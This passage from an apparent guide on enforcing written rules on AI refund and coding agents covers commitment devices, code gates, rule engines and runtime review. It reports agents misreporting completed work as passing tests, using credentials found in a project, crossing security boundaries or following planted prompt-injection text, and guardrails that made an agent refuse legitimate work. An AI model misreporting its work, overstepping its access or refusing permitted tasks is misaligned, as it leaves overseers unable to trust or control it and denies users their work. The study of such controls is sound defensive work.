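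Checking finished work against a record is easier when both documents have the same structure. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, used language models to compare the original and latest registry entries for 150 trials. These entries list each outcome in labelled fields. The method found 97 percent of changed outcomes, and 95 percent of its flags were correct. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, though people still needed about 27 minutes per trial to check the output. A company could get some of this benefit by having the approver fill in fields for the order, amount and date instead of writing an email.

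### Why most flags can be false

A fairly accurate checker can still produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes and 2 percent of them violate a record. A checker that detects 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant changes would flag 160 violations and 490 compliant changes.

| | Changes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 200 | 160 |
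| Compliant | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 650 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags are real, or about one in four:

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25

The checker also misses 40 violations. Catching every violation would raise the share of flags that are real to only 29 percent, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would raise it to 62 percent. That share matters because a reviewer who finds that three in four flags are false may soon stop reading them carefully.

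The import checker in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* examined 7,480 code changes and flagged 30. Human review confirmed 14 of those as violations. The checker wrongly flagged only about 0.2 percent of compliant changes, but violations were about as rare as these false flags, so more than half of its flags were false.

Accuracy figures from a test with many violations can therefore be misleading when violations are rare in practice. In the hand-checked sample of ADR decisions, 21 percent were violations, and 93 percent of Marco-o1's violation verdicts were correct. If only 2 percent of decisions were violations and the model's error rates stayed the same, about half of its violation verdicts would be correct. The problem is greater in the registry comparison, where 84 percent of the matched outcomes had changed. The results of Ying and colleagues imply that their method also flagged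 roughly a quarter of the unchanged outcomes. If changes were rare, fewer than one flag in ten would mark a real change.

### What happens after detection

A violation may go unfixed even after it is found. Buckley, Ali and colleagues (2015), in *Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation*, studied five software systems at four financial companies. For each system, an experienced developer, usually its architect, drew the intended design and linked it to the code. A tool then showed where the code departed from the design. Four to seven months later, developers had removed no more than half of the violations in any system and none in two of them, and they had no plans to fix the rest.

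Only one of the participants changed any code. More often, they changed the design drawing to match the code, sometimes for a good reason. One architect asked his team about code that bypassed the official interfaces and learned that using those interfaces would badly slow the system. In other cases, the participants had no staff to spare, gave priority to new features, or found the violations too deeply embedded in the code.

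Five systems are a small sample, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Buckley and colleagues describe an earlier study at IBM in which developers received lists of violations every four or five months for two years and removed none. In the import checker study, 50 of the 51 rules flagged as already broken when written were still broken at the end, although the study followed the typical file for only 67 days. That count also leaves out partial repairs. For example, one project cut its forbidden imports of one library from 132 to 74.

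The same study found little sign that coding agents were making repairs easier. Agents helped with only 2 of the 29 changes that removed forbidden imports, compared with the roughly 7 expected from their share of all changes.

A formal process seems to help. At another company that Buckley and colleagues describe, conformance checks were standard, the team had a set procedure for removing violations, and the number of violations fell over the product's lifetime. The company built a family of related products, so it may have had more reason than most to keep its design consistent.

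ADR 14 has no such procedure. The finance director could add a sentence to its Confirmation section: "The accountant reports each violation to the finance director, who decides within a week whether to recover the money, change the agent's set-up or supersede this record."

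## Why commitment devices work and when they fail

ADR 14 requires an agent to withhold a payment when paying would finish its job. People face a similar conflict when they decide on Sunday to start saving on Monday. Some of them arrange in advance to make the decision hard to reverse, and economists call such an arrangement a commitment device. Research on these devices shows what can make a decision binding, though most of it concerns people who chose to bind themselves.

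### A plan that reverses overnight

Suppose a task costs someone 10 units of effort on Tuesday and brings a benefit of 15 on Wednesday. She counts anything in the present at full value and anything in the future at 0.6 of its value. On Monday, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the task is worth

0.6 × (−10) + 0.6 × 15 = 3

and she plans to do it. On Tuesday, the effort is in the present and only the benefit is discounted:

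−10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1

She now prefers to skip the task, although she has learned nothing new about it. This reversal is called time inconsistency, and it results from present bias, the extra weight she gives to the present.

A stake can make her stick to the plan. On Monday she gives a friend 2 units, which the friend will keep on Tuesday if she hasn't done the task. She would lose 2 by skipping it, while doing it leaves her only 1 worse off on balance, so she does it. Any stake above 1 works if she loses it at once. A delayed penalty is weaker. A stake of 1.5 that she would lose on Wednesday counts as only 0.9 on Tuesday, which is not enough.

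*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) gave an early formal account of this problem and showed that impatience alone does not cause it. If each extra day of delay multiplied the value of an outcome by 0.6, the task would be worth −0.6 on Monday and −1 on Tuesday. She would never plan to do it, so she would have no plan to abandon. In Strotz's model, people reliably keep to their plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate.

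Someone who knows that she will abandon her plans can either commit herself in advance or choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Strotz committed himself by taking his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though he could have used the interest from being paid sooner.

### Promises, stakes and locks

A soft commitment device, such as a promise, a reminder or a label on a savings jar, does not change the person's options or their material consequences. It works only if breaking the commitment feels bad enough, which in the example means worse than losing 1 unit. A stake adds a penalty for breaking the commitment, while a lock removes the option of breaking it.

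A rule that an agent only reads is a soft commitment device because the agent can still break it, whereas a gate blocks the action. A record that someone checks later works as a commitment device only if somebody faces a consequence for a breach. The financial companies that found violations in their software and left them there had a way to detect breaches, but nobody faced a consequence for them.

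### When other people expect the exception

A rule can be useful even to someone who has no present bias. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where a government doesn't want anyone to build. Once houses are there, the government's best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People can predict this, so they build. The government makes the best decision available at each point, yet the result is worse than if a law had prohibited building.

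Kydland and Prescott make the same argument about inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its usual level only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government free to choose its policy each year will be tempted to raise inflation above what people expect, but people learn to expect the higher inflation. The country then has higher inflation without lower unemployment. They recommend simple rules, so that any deviation is obvious, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies.

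This argument applies to refunds. Suppose an agent refunds 900 dollars without approval whenever a customer describes an emergency. Each refund may be reasonable, but once customers learn about this, more of them will describe emergencies. The finance director therefore has a reason to restrict exceptions even if the agent judges individual cases well. How strict the rule should be depends partly on how quickly customers would learn, which is an open question.

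### Locked savings accounts

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested a commitment device with a rural bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was its only special feature. Of the clients offered the account, 202 (28 percent) opened one.

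After a year, clients assigned to receive the offer had increased their savings at the bank by 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more than a control group. That was about 81 percent of the average balance before the experiment. The 411 pesos is an average that includes clients who turned the account down, so the effect on those who opened one was probably larger.

However, the estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. A third group was visited and encouraged to save in their existing accounts, and the difference in average savings between this group and the clients offered the lock could be due to chance. Clients offered the lock were 5.6 percentage points more likely than the third group to have increased their savings at all, which is better evidence that the account itself helped.

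Half of the locked accounts still contained only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. The lock prevented withdrawals but did nothing to make people deposit more. A payment gate has the same limitation, because it can stop an unapproved refund but can't make the agent ask for approval or report that the refund is waiting.

Most clients also bought a locked money box, and only the bank had the key. The box was easy to break, so Ashraf and colleagues describe it as a mostly psychological barrier.

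### Smokers who staked their own money

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a later contract from the same bank, which let smokers put money into an account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, the bank returned the money. If they failed or didn't take the test, it went to charity. Of 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11 percent) signed. By the end, they had deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

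Two-thirds of the smokers who signed the contract failed the test and lost their money. But smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely than a control group to pass a surprise test a year after the offer. That improvement was large relative to the control group's pass rate, which was between 9 and 15 percent, depending on how Giné and colleagues counted people who were not tested.

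It is less clear that the stake caused the improvement. The table shows the share of smokers who passed the one-year test in the largest of the experiment's three rounds, counting untested people as smokers.

| Group | Number of people | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 531 | 8.5% |
| Offered the contract | 515 | 11.5% |
| Offered it and signed | 49 | 18.4% |
| Offered it and declined | 466 | 10.7% |

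So few people signed the contract that they account for only about one of the three percentage points between the first two rows. The other two come from people who declined and had no money at stake. Giné and colleagues suggest that knowing about the contract may have made quitting seem more feasible. The difference could also be due to chance, since the gap between the first two rows is not statistically significant in this round.

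The experiment also offered another group a soft device, pocket-sized cards with pictures of the damage that smoking does, and almost everyone accepted one. A year later, 40 percent remembered the cards and knew where theirs were, and 6 percent said they actively used them. Giné and colleagues found little evidence that the cards helped anyone quit.

### The retracted study of deadlines

For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence on self-imposed deadlines was a 2002 paper by Ariely and Wertenbroch. In one experiment, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three texts. Those with weekly deadlines reportedly did best, those who set their own deadlines came second, and those with a single final deadline did worst. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

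In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading experiment with 120 people and found that deadlines had a negligible effect. Their sample was large enough to detect the enormous effects reported in the original paper, but it might have missed a modest benefit. More than half of the participants failed to submit all three texts.

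The original data also had serious problems. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2026) reports that 18 of the 20 people in the final-deadline group had a "twin" with the same score on each of the three texts, and concludes that someone tampered with the data or fabricated them. The original paper's other main experiment compared grades in two sections of a university course. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* finds that someone had altered 13 of the 49 grades in the section that set its own deadlines, 12 of them in the direction that supported the original paper's hypothesis. *An Update* (Ariely, 2026) acknowledges serious anomalies and says that the surviving records are not sufficient to explain them.

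One part of the original finding held up in the replication. Of the 40 people who were free to set their own deadlines, 37 set at least some. An earlier experiment by Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, had a similar result. Students were keen to set deadlines, but the deadlines did not seem to help them complete more tasks. People's enthusiasm for a commitment device is therefore poor evidence that it works.

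### Penalties that are too weak

Anett John tested another savings account in the Philippines, in which clients agreed to pay regular instalments and chose their own penalty for missing them. *When Commitment Fails* (Innovations for Poverty Action, 2014) reports that savings rose considerably on average, but many clients missed their instalments and paid the penalty. They had overestimated their self-control and chosen penalties too small to hold them to the plan.

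In the earlier example, this can leave her worse off than having no contract. Suppose she believes on Monday that she will weight the future at 0.65 on Tuesday, but she actually weights it at 0.6. She expects the task to be worth −10 + 0.65 × 15 = −0.25, so she thinks a stake of 0.5 is enough. On Tuesday the task is worth −1 to her, so she skips it and loses the 0.5. Without a contract, she would still have skipped the task but lost nothing.

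Choosing a commitment may not show that a person knows she has a self-control problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered gym members some contracts that rewarded them only if they went often, and others that rewarded them only if they went less. Many people who chose the first kind also chose the second, which someone trying to overcome laziness would have little reason to do. Some may have been confused by the offer or wanted to please the researchers.

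### Commitment against flexibility

Strotz thought the puzzle was why people do not commit themselves more often. His answer was that they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they also value keeping their options open.

Suppose the cost of the task varies from day to day while its benefit stays at 15. Judged a day earlier, the task is worth doing whenever it costs less than 15. The table compares a stake of 2, a stake of 5 and a lock that leaves no way to skip the task.

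| Cost on the day | Worth doing, judged a day earlier? | Stake of 2 | Stake of 5 | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Does it | Does it | Does it |
| 13 | Yes | Skips it and pays | Does it | Does it |
| 20 | No | Skips it and pays | Skips it and pays | Does it anyway |

The small stake fails when the temptation to skip is stronger than usual, and the lock fails when she should skip. A stake of 5 leads to the best decision in all three cases, though she still loses 5 on the day when she is right to skip. To choose that stake, she has to know in advance how strong the temptation could be and how bad a real emergency would be.

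A lock with narrow exceptions is another solution. The locked savings accounts allowed early withdrawal for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The client had to prove it with a hospital bill, a death certificate or a document from a local official. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. Clients had agreed to the exceptions beforehand, and each one required evidence from someone else, so a client could not withdraw early just by deciding that her situation was special.

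The exceptions in ADR 14 work in much the same way, because each needs a signature from someone other than the agent. An agent allowed to decide for itself what counts as exceptional has more flexibility, but it can also justify an exception with the same reasoning that tempted it to break the rule.

### Binding oneself and binding others

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard image of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and extended the idea to constitutions, which a society seems to use to bind its future self.

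Elster doubted this extension by the time he wrote *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). The people who write a constitution often want to bind others, such as their political rivals or the next generation. A society also has no equivalent of Ulysses's sailors, since nobody outside it holds it to its commitments. Some constitutional limits may still be self-binding. Kydland and Prescott describe a majority of workers who give up the power to seize capitalists' wealth. If the promise is credible, the capitalists save and invest more, which raises the workers' wages.

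The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that binding oneself can also influence others. A negotiator who can't make a concession may get a better deal than one who can, provided the other side knows it. Similarly, a manager who knows that the payment system will reject an unapproved refund has little reason to press the agent to pay it.

The finance director writes ADR 14, but it mostly binds the agent and the manager, who face the temptation to break it. This makes some results from research on people less relevant. The savers and smokers volunteered, and their contracts could rely on their wish to save or quit. The company doesn't need the agent to volunteer, but it also can't assume that the agent has a goal the rule serves, beyond any that its training and instructions have given it.

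### What carries over to an AI agent

Answering this question doesn't require knowing whether language models have present bias. In *Unfinished-Bench*, an agent left a research grant unpaid, then paid it after receiving an instruction from the harness to continue. The change in behaviour may look like weakened resolve, but the agent's instructions had also changed.

Locks carry over best to AI agents because they work whatever the agent's reasons for acting. Shin's agents, for example, complied far more often once the shortcut tool was removed. One model still mostly failed to comply, so removing the shortcut didn't ensure that the agent did the work, just as locking the savings accounts didn't ensure deposits.

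A lock also needs someone else to hold the key. If the agent can read the file that contains the approver's credential, the payment limit is about as secure as the savers' money boxes. The company has to design its software so that the agent can't get the credential or change the limit.

It is harder to see how a stake could work, because an agent has no savings to lose and its session will usually be over before anyone finds the breach. Developers can penalise breaches during training, which may change how a model behaves later, but the finance director can't do that to a model the company rents. She can only describe a penalty in the prompt, and when Okamoto and colleagues mentioned a small fine and an unlikely audit, some models complied less.

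The company could instead put the stake on a person, for example by charging every unapproved refund to the manager's budget. The manager would then have a reason to tell the agent that large refunds can wait. This argument is based on how stakes affect people, and no experiment described here tests it with a manager and an agent.

A promise depends on a disposition to keep it, and Shin's results show that an agent's agreement is weak evidence of that disposition. Yet soft devices sometimes work much better on agents than the cards did on smokers. Chen's agents obeyed every policy in view, and GLM 5.3 almost always obeyed document rules that some other models usually broke. It seems reasonable to attribute such differences to dispositions the models acquired in training, but those experiments measured only behaviour.

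No experiment appears to have compared a promise, a stake and a lock on the same agent with the same rule. The ranking of locks first and promises last therefore rests partly on reasoning rather than direct evidence, and it may not hold for every model. With a reliable model, a clear instruction could prevent more harm than a lock that covers only some payment methods.

The finance director can make the same mistake as John's clients. If she has watched an agent handle hundreds of small refunds correctly, she may conclude that a written rule is enough, even though none of those refunds gave the agent a reason to break it. A saver choosing her own penalty has to guess how she will behave when she wants the money, but the director can test the agent first. She can run it a hundred times on a simulated queue, with the approver away and a five o'clock deadline, and count the unapproved payments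 before deciding how strong the commitment device must be.

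## Turning a written decision into a technical block

If the finance director's simulated runs produce unapproved payments, rewording ADR 14 may not be enough. She can have the payment system refuse such payments, whatever the agent decides. To do this, someone has to turn the rule into a test that a program can run.

### The refund rule as a test

A programmer needs to know three things about the rule:

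- The action is paying a refund.
- The condition is that the total refunded on the order stays within 500 dollars, or that a signed approval names the order and the amount.
- The data are the earlier refunds on the order and the signed approvals.

If R is the total already refunded on an order and a is the new refund, the payment tool pays only when

R + a ≤ 500, or an unused signed approval matches the order and the amount a.

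When the agent requests a second refund of 450 dollars on one order, the tool checks for an approval of that amount on that order. If there is none, it blocks the refund and returns a message such as "Refund held. Ask the approver, or leave it unpaid and report it."

The test belongs in the payment tool because the agent cannot pay without calling that tool. The tool should also look up R and the approval directly. If the agent supplied them, a wrong figure would be enough to pass the test.

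Writing the test forces the company to settle details that ADR 14 leaves open. The record doesn't require an approval to be unused, but without that condition one signature could authorize the same payment twice. If two agents each request 450 dollars on a new order at the same moment, the tool could read R as zero for both, so it has to handle requests for the same order one at a time. Store credit must count toward R. The deputy may sign only when the approver is away, which the tool can check only with access to a staff calendar. The company could instead accept either signature at any time, but the gate would then be slightly less strict than the record.

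Simple tests of this kind can enforce many of the requirements placed on agents. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 126 requirements for a customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Hong and colleagues judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74 percent), and that 88 of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as validating the inputs to a tool. When the enforceable requirements were only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20 to 78 percent of tasks. Enforcing them in code eliminated a large class of these violations without lowering the share of tasks completed. Hong and colleagues suggest that when the code refuses an action, the agent gets clear feedback and can try something permitted. The 74 percent figure is rough because it depends on their own judgement of what code can enforce, and because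 a language model wrote the medical policy.

### A rule that needs judgement

The customer-service policy also includes the rule "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it". If a customer writes, "You have ruined my holiday. What are you going to do about it?", someone has to judge whether that is an explicit request, because the answer can't be looked up in a database. The offer is also hard to intercept because the agent makes it in a chat message, and a check in the payment tool would run only later, when the agent tried to pay.

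Hong and colleagues give an enforceable substitute that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A program can test that, but it is a different rule from checking whether the customer asked for compensation. A customer who writes "I want my money back" would get nothing, and the agent could still promise money that it has no way to send. A second language model could judge whether the customer had asked, but it would sometimes be wrong.

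They found three other kinds of requirement that are hard to check with a simple test: rules about tone, rules against making up information, and rules about the order in which to gather information. The company could enforce the last kind by splitting the job between two agents, so that the second starts only when the first has collected what it needs. But redesigning the system this way is a lot of work to enforce one sentence in a policy.

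### Rules without a ready-made control

A company that owns its payment tool can add a test to it, but many developers rely on the controls that come with their coding agent. To measure how often these controls are enough, Yan compared the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with the permission settings and other built-in controls that Claude Code documents. Under the strict standard, a control had to cover the whole rule without extra code.

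| Who judged the match | Security rules with a matching control |
|---|---|
| A language model, on all 870 rules it had identified | 16.6% |
| One person, using a loose standard on a sample | 14.3% |
| Two people, using the strict standard on the same sample | 4.4% |

The result depends mostly on what counts as a match between a written rule and a technical block. One rule in the files was "never merge to main, only the user does that". A permission setting can block the merge command, which counts as a match under the loose standard but not under the strict one, because the setting can't distinguish a permitted merge from a forbidden one. A rule's wording does little to predict whether it has a match. By the language model's count, 23 percent of "never" rules and 25 percent of "always" rules had one.

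These rates cover only the rules that Yan's program found by searching for words such as "must" and "never". A person who read 50 of the files in full counted 95 security rules, of which the program had found 63 (66 percent). It often missed rules written as plain statements. The files also came mostly from new, little-known projects, so the rates may not apply to large companies.

A rule without a matching control may still be enforceable with custom code. Yan excluded custom code, and by that standard ADR 14 would have no match, because a permission setting cannot add up the refunds on an order. This exclusion is probably the main reason Yan's rates are so far below the 74 percent that Hong and colleagues report. They counted anything that code could enforce, and they studied agents with narrow jobs and purpose-built tools. In practice, most developers who write a security rule would also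 need to write code.

### *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare a rules file with a gate. The preregistered experiment used four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The agents worked with a 278-word rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no file. Dhuri turned off the agents' own permission prompts to isolate the file's effect.

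In the first part, the agents extended small programs, and Dhuri scored the results with hidden tests. Codex CLI averaged 99.0 percent without the rules file and 67.7 percent with it. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

The cause was a conflict between two rules. Agents had to implement exactly what the task specified, but they also had to require an idempotency key (a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request) wherever a request might be sent twice. Codex CLI added this requirement to parts of the program where the task had not specified it, so the hidden tests, which never sent a key, failed. Codex CLI's reading was defensible because the file also required agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. Dhuri had not planned the conflict, and the hidden tests encode Dhuri's own, looser reading.

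In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, but the task was not complete. The 11 steps came from only four programs, because an error in the first step carried over into later ones.

A gate would not have prevented this loss, since Codex CLI did nothing forbidden. If Dhuri had turned the strict reading into a gate, the gate would have forced all four agents into the same mistake.

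In the second part, three of the agents did tasks that gave them a chance to cross a security boundary, for example by using an off-limits part of a service or by following an instruction planted in a document. The rules file had an extra rule about that boundary. At three of the four boundaries, Dhuri could place a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate was a filter with a fixed list of forbidden requests and no language model.

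Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 steps behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked them all. This result was almost guaranteed because Dhuri designed the boundaries and wrote the list of forbidden requests to match, whereas in a company, writing that list is the hard part.

Dhuri had planned to run agents with and without the rules file, both with the gate and without it. Because of an error in the run script, they met these three boundaries only behind the gate, so the experiment can't show how often agents with the rules file would have crossed if nothing had stopped them. Agents with the neutral file ran only without the gate. Forbidden requests reached the mock service in 7 of their 45 runs, though the service itself refused three of them. Each file condition had only 15 runs at each boundary, fewer than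 the 20 the registration required for a verdict, and a difference between 3 attempts and 2 means nothing.

One result is weak evidence that the file mattered. In all five relevant runs without the file, OpenCode used a credential it had found in the project. In five runs with the file, no such credential reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt.

Dhuri concludes that the rules file acted as advice. The best support is that one of the four agents that read the file understood it differently from the others. There are too few boundary results to show how good the advice was.

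### Rule engines

A company with many rules may prefer to keep them in one place instead of building each into a separate tool. A runtime rule engine intercepts the agent's proposed actions and checks them against a list. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, one or more checks and an enforcement. In their example, the engine pauses a money transfer and asks the user to confirm it if the recipient is not a family member. ADR 14 might look like this:

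```
rule @hold_large_refund
trigger PayRefund
check
    total_would_exceed_500
    !has_matching_approval
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The finance director could read this rule and confirm that it is what she meant. But a programmer still has to write the two checks, and that is where all the difficulties with store credit and simultaneous requests arise. Enforcement can also mean asking a person, taking some other fixed action, or having a language model reconsider. With the last option, the rule is no longer a gate, because a model again decides whether to go ahead.

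In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe code runs, all hazardous actions in simulated household tasks, and all traffic violations in a set of driving scenarios. It added only milliseconds of computing time, though a person asked to confirm an action will take far longer. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For household tasks, about 96 percent of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71 percent of the hazards. Reviewers of generated rules should therefore look mainly for hazards the rules miss.

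A newer engine, *VIGIL* (2026), uses a language model to translate written rules into a form that a logic solver can check. Each run took 4.38 seconds on average. The translation accounted for 92.5 percent of that time, and the check took 0.27 seconds. Either engine's delay is small for an agent that works for several minutes.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) converts whole rules files into checks. A model rewrites each instruction as a standalone statement, then generates a program to test it. Some programs block forbidden commands before they run, while others inspect the code and report violations for the agent to fix. For rules that need judgement, such as a ban on using another component's stored data, a language model reviews the change but can only issue a warning.

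On 300 programming tasks, 88.3 percent of the final patches had no violations with ContextCov, compared with 67.0 percent when the agent had only the rules file. With ContextCov, the agent also solved slightly more tasks (57.3 percent instead of 53.0), but the average run took longer (422 seconds instead of 328).

These figures somewhat overstate compliance, because Sharma measured violations with the same checks that had told the agent what to fix. When people reviewed a sample of violations the checks had flagged in existing code, 83 percent were real. A language model wrote the rules files from each project's documentation and settings, so they may have been easier to convert than files developers write for themselves.

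ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. For example, it turns "Use pnpm" into a ban on three competing package tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant the rule for only one folder. Sharma argues that a false alarm is better than an unnoticed violation, since the developer can respond by making the rule more precise. That is reasonable if someone is available to fix the rule, but an agent working overnight would have to stop or work around the block.

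Better tools can reduce misbehaviour, as can stricter checks. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents often acted before reading the code their changes depended on, and changed more than the user had asked. The failures varied more with each harness's tools than with the underlying model. Combining permission rules with purpose-built tools reduced misbehaviour by at most 52 percent while preserving task performance.

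### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

A refund agent has to read customers' messages, and any message could contain text disguised as an instruction from the company, an attack called prompt injection. A rule in the agent's context is a weak defence because the rule and the fake instruction are both text, and the model could follow either one.

In another design, a model writes the plan from the manager's request alone, before the agent sees any untrusted material. Software then carries out the plan. The customers' messages can supply information for the steps but can't add or change steps. Hong and colleagues describe two such systems, *f*-secure and CaMeL, as separating control flow (which actions happen, and in what order) from data flow (the information those actions use).

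For the refund queue, the fixed plan might be to read a request, find the order, pay if the rule permits it and otherwise hold the refund. If a customer writes, "The director has approved all refunds today," the request is handled the same way, because no step looks for approvals in customer messages. The customer could still claim a false amount, since the plan takes the amount from the message. FIDES, another system that Hong and colleagues cite, addresses this problem by tracking how trustworthy each piece of information is, so that software can refuse to use an unverified amount in a payment.

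The main drawback is that the agent loses flexibility. If a customer paid with two cards and the plan has no step for that, the agent can't improvise one. The fixed executor that Oota and colleagues tested has the same limitation, and DeepSeek-V4 completed fewer WebArena tasks with that executor than when it was given the plan as text.

These designs also take more engineering. Only five of the 93 enforceable requirements that Hong and colleagues identified needed information tracking or rules about the order of actions. A company that mainly wants to prevent unapproved refunds should probably start with the test in the payment tool, which works no matter what the agent has read.

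### Guardrails made of text

Researchers also use the word "guardrail" for instructions that don't block any actions. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) derives 15 such guardrails from 461 records of coding agents going wrong. Each describes a situation, what not to do in it, any exceptions and a safe alternative. The agent loads the relevant ones before it acts, but they don't intercept its actions or change its permissions.

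Dai and Wang tested the guardrails with Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Each of the 100 tasks included one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent did every task three times with the guardrails and three times without.

| Outcome | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
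| Fully successful runs | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Runs in which the agent refused legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |

This is a large improvement for a cost increase of only 2.5 percent. However, the reviewers could see which runs had the guardrails, which may have influenced their judgements. Refusals also increased, a warning that advice, like a gate, can stop work that should continue. More than a quarter of the runs with guardrails still included abnormal behaviour, which is far too many if that behaviour is an irreversible payment.

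Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, use "guardrail" to mean a negatively worded instruction. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on programming tasks and concluded that prohibitions help agents while positive instructions can harm them. They tested 18 rules on 35 tasks by removing one rule at a time. The three rules whose removal lowered success by more than five points were all prohibitions, and the four whose removal raised it by more than five points were all positive instructions. The other 11 rules made little difference.

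The title claims more than this evidence supports. The pattern is based on seven rules, and it disappears if the threshold is ten points instead of five. Only one rule, "do not refactor unrelated code", had a significant effect on its own, and that effect would not remain significant after correcting for testing 18 rules. Zhang and colleagues call the pattern suggestive.

The study also reports that random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones. On 58 tasks, both raised the success rate from 50.0 to 63.8 percent, and all seven kinds of rules file tested did better than no file. But all seven comparisons used the same single set of runs without rules, so if agents happened to do badly in those runs, every file would look helpful. In the next experiment, which repeated the runs without rules three times, their success rate was 60.3 percent, and adding up to 50 rules made no significant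 difference. The study measured whether agents solved the tasks, not whether they obeyed the rules, so it gives the finance director little reason to think that phrasing ADR 14 as a prohibition would make an agent more likely to follow it.

### What a gate cannot cover

A gate works only for the cases its author thought of. Suppose the company gives the agent a new tool for sending gift cards, and nobody connects it to the refund test. The agent could settle a complaint with a 900-dollar gift card, and the payment tool would have no record of it. The company could block every action not on an approved list, but this would also stop useful actions that nobody remembered to include. False alarms can also persist. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a project in which the same false alarm recurred weeks later.

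A gate also can't check whether a payment serves the purpose of the rule, because its tests only compare numbers and signatures. Under the refund test, the agent can pay 480 dollars to a customer who invented a complaint, or 900 dollars if it misled the approver into signing. The same test will hold a 900-dollar refund that everyone agrees the company owes. If the agent settles one 900-dollar claim by refunding 450 dollars on each of two orders, both payments will pass. The finance director could add a limit per customer, but a business that places fifty orders a week might reach it with honest returns. Adding more tests of this kind still wouldn't establish whether a customer deserves the money.

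## Review during the work compared with decisions written before it

Review during the work can catch some cases that a gate misses. Which cases it catches depends on when the reviewer looks and how much she can see.

### Four kinds of runtime review

The most familiar kind of review during the work is approval of each action. The harness pauses before every payment and shows the reviewer the order, the customer and the amount. She can catch a slip such as a refund of 4,500 dollars where the agent meant 450. Someone who had approved only the plan couldn't catch it, because a high-level plan doesn't show the details of each tool call, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. But a payment can look correct by itself and still break a rule. If the customer has already received 450 dollars on the order, a prompt that shows only the new refund of 450 doesn't reveal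 the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this as a difficulty that agents add to the old problem of approval prompts, since the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action.

With checkpoints, the agent works alone until a set point, such as when it has sorted the queue into refunds to pay and refunds to hold. The reviewer then sees the whole list, so she can spot two refunds on one order, and she is interrupted only once for forty requests. The checkpoint has to come before the agent does anything irreversible, such as paying a refund, so that the reviewer can still stop it.

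A reviewer can also ask the agent to justify what it has just done before letting it continue. This might reveal that the agent treated the manager's order as a sign-off. Alternatively, a program can automatically compare the work with the record and send the agent a message naming the rule it broke. The program stays consistent however long the work runs, but it finds only problems that somebody has written a check for.

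A person reviewing live can catch things that the finance director did not foresee when she wrote ADR 14, such as an invented complaint or a new gift-card tool that nobody connected to the limit. But a written decision applies even when nobody is watching. The director also made it before there was a queue to clear, whereas a manager who reviews refunds at ten to five has the same deadline as the agent. Without a record, two reviewers may approve different refunds because they understand the rule differently.

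### Three jobs that no agent could finish within the rules

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested how a user's behaviour during the work affects whether an agent breaks a documented rule. They used a persistence instruction much like the one in *Unfinished-Bench* and three tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule:

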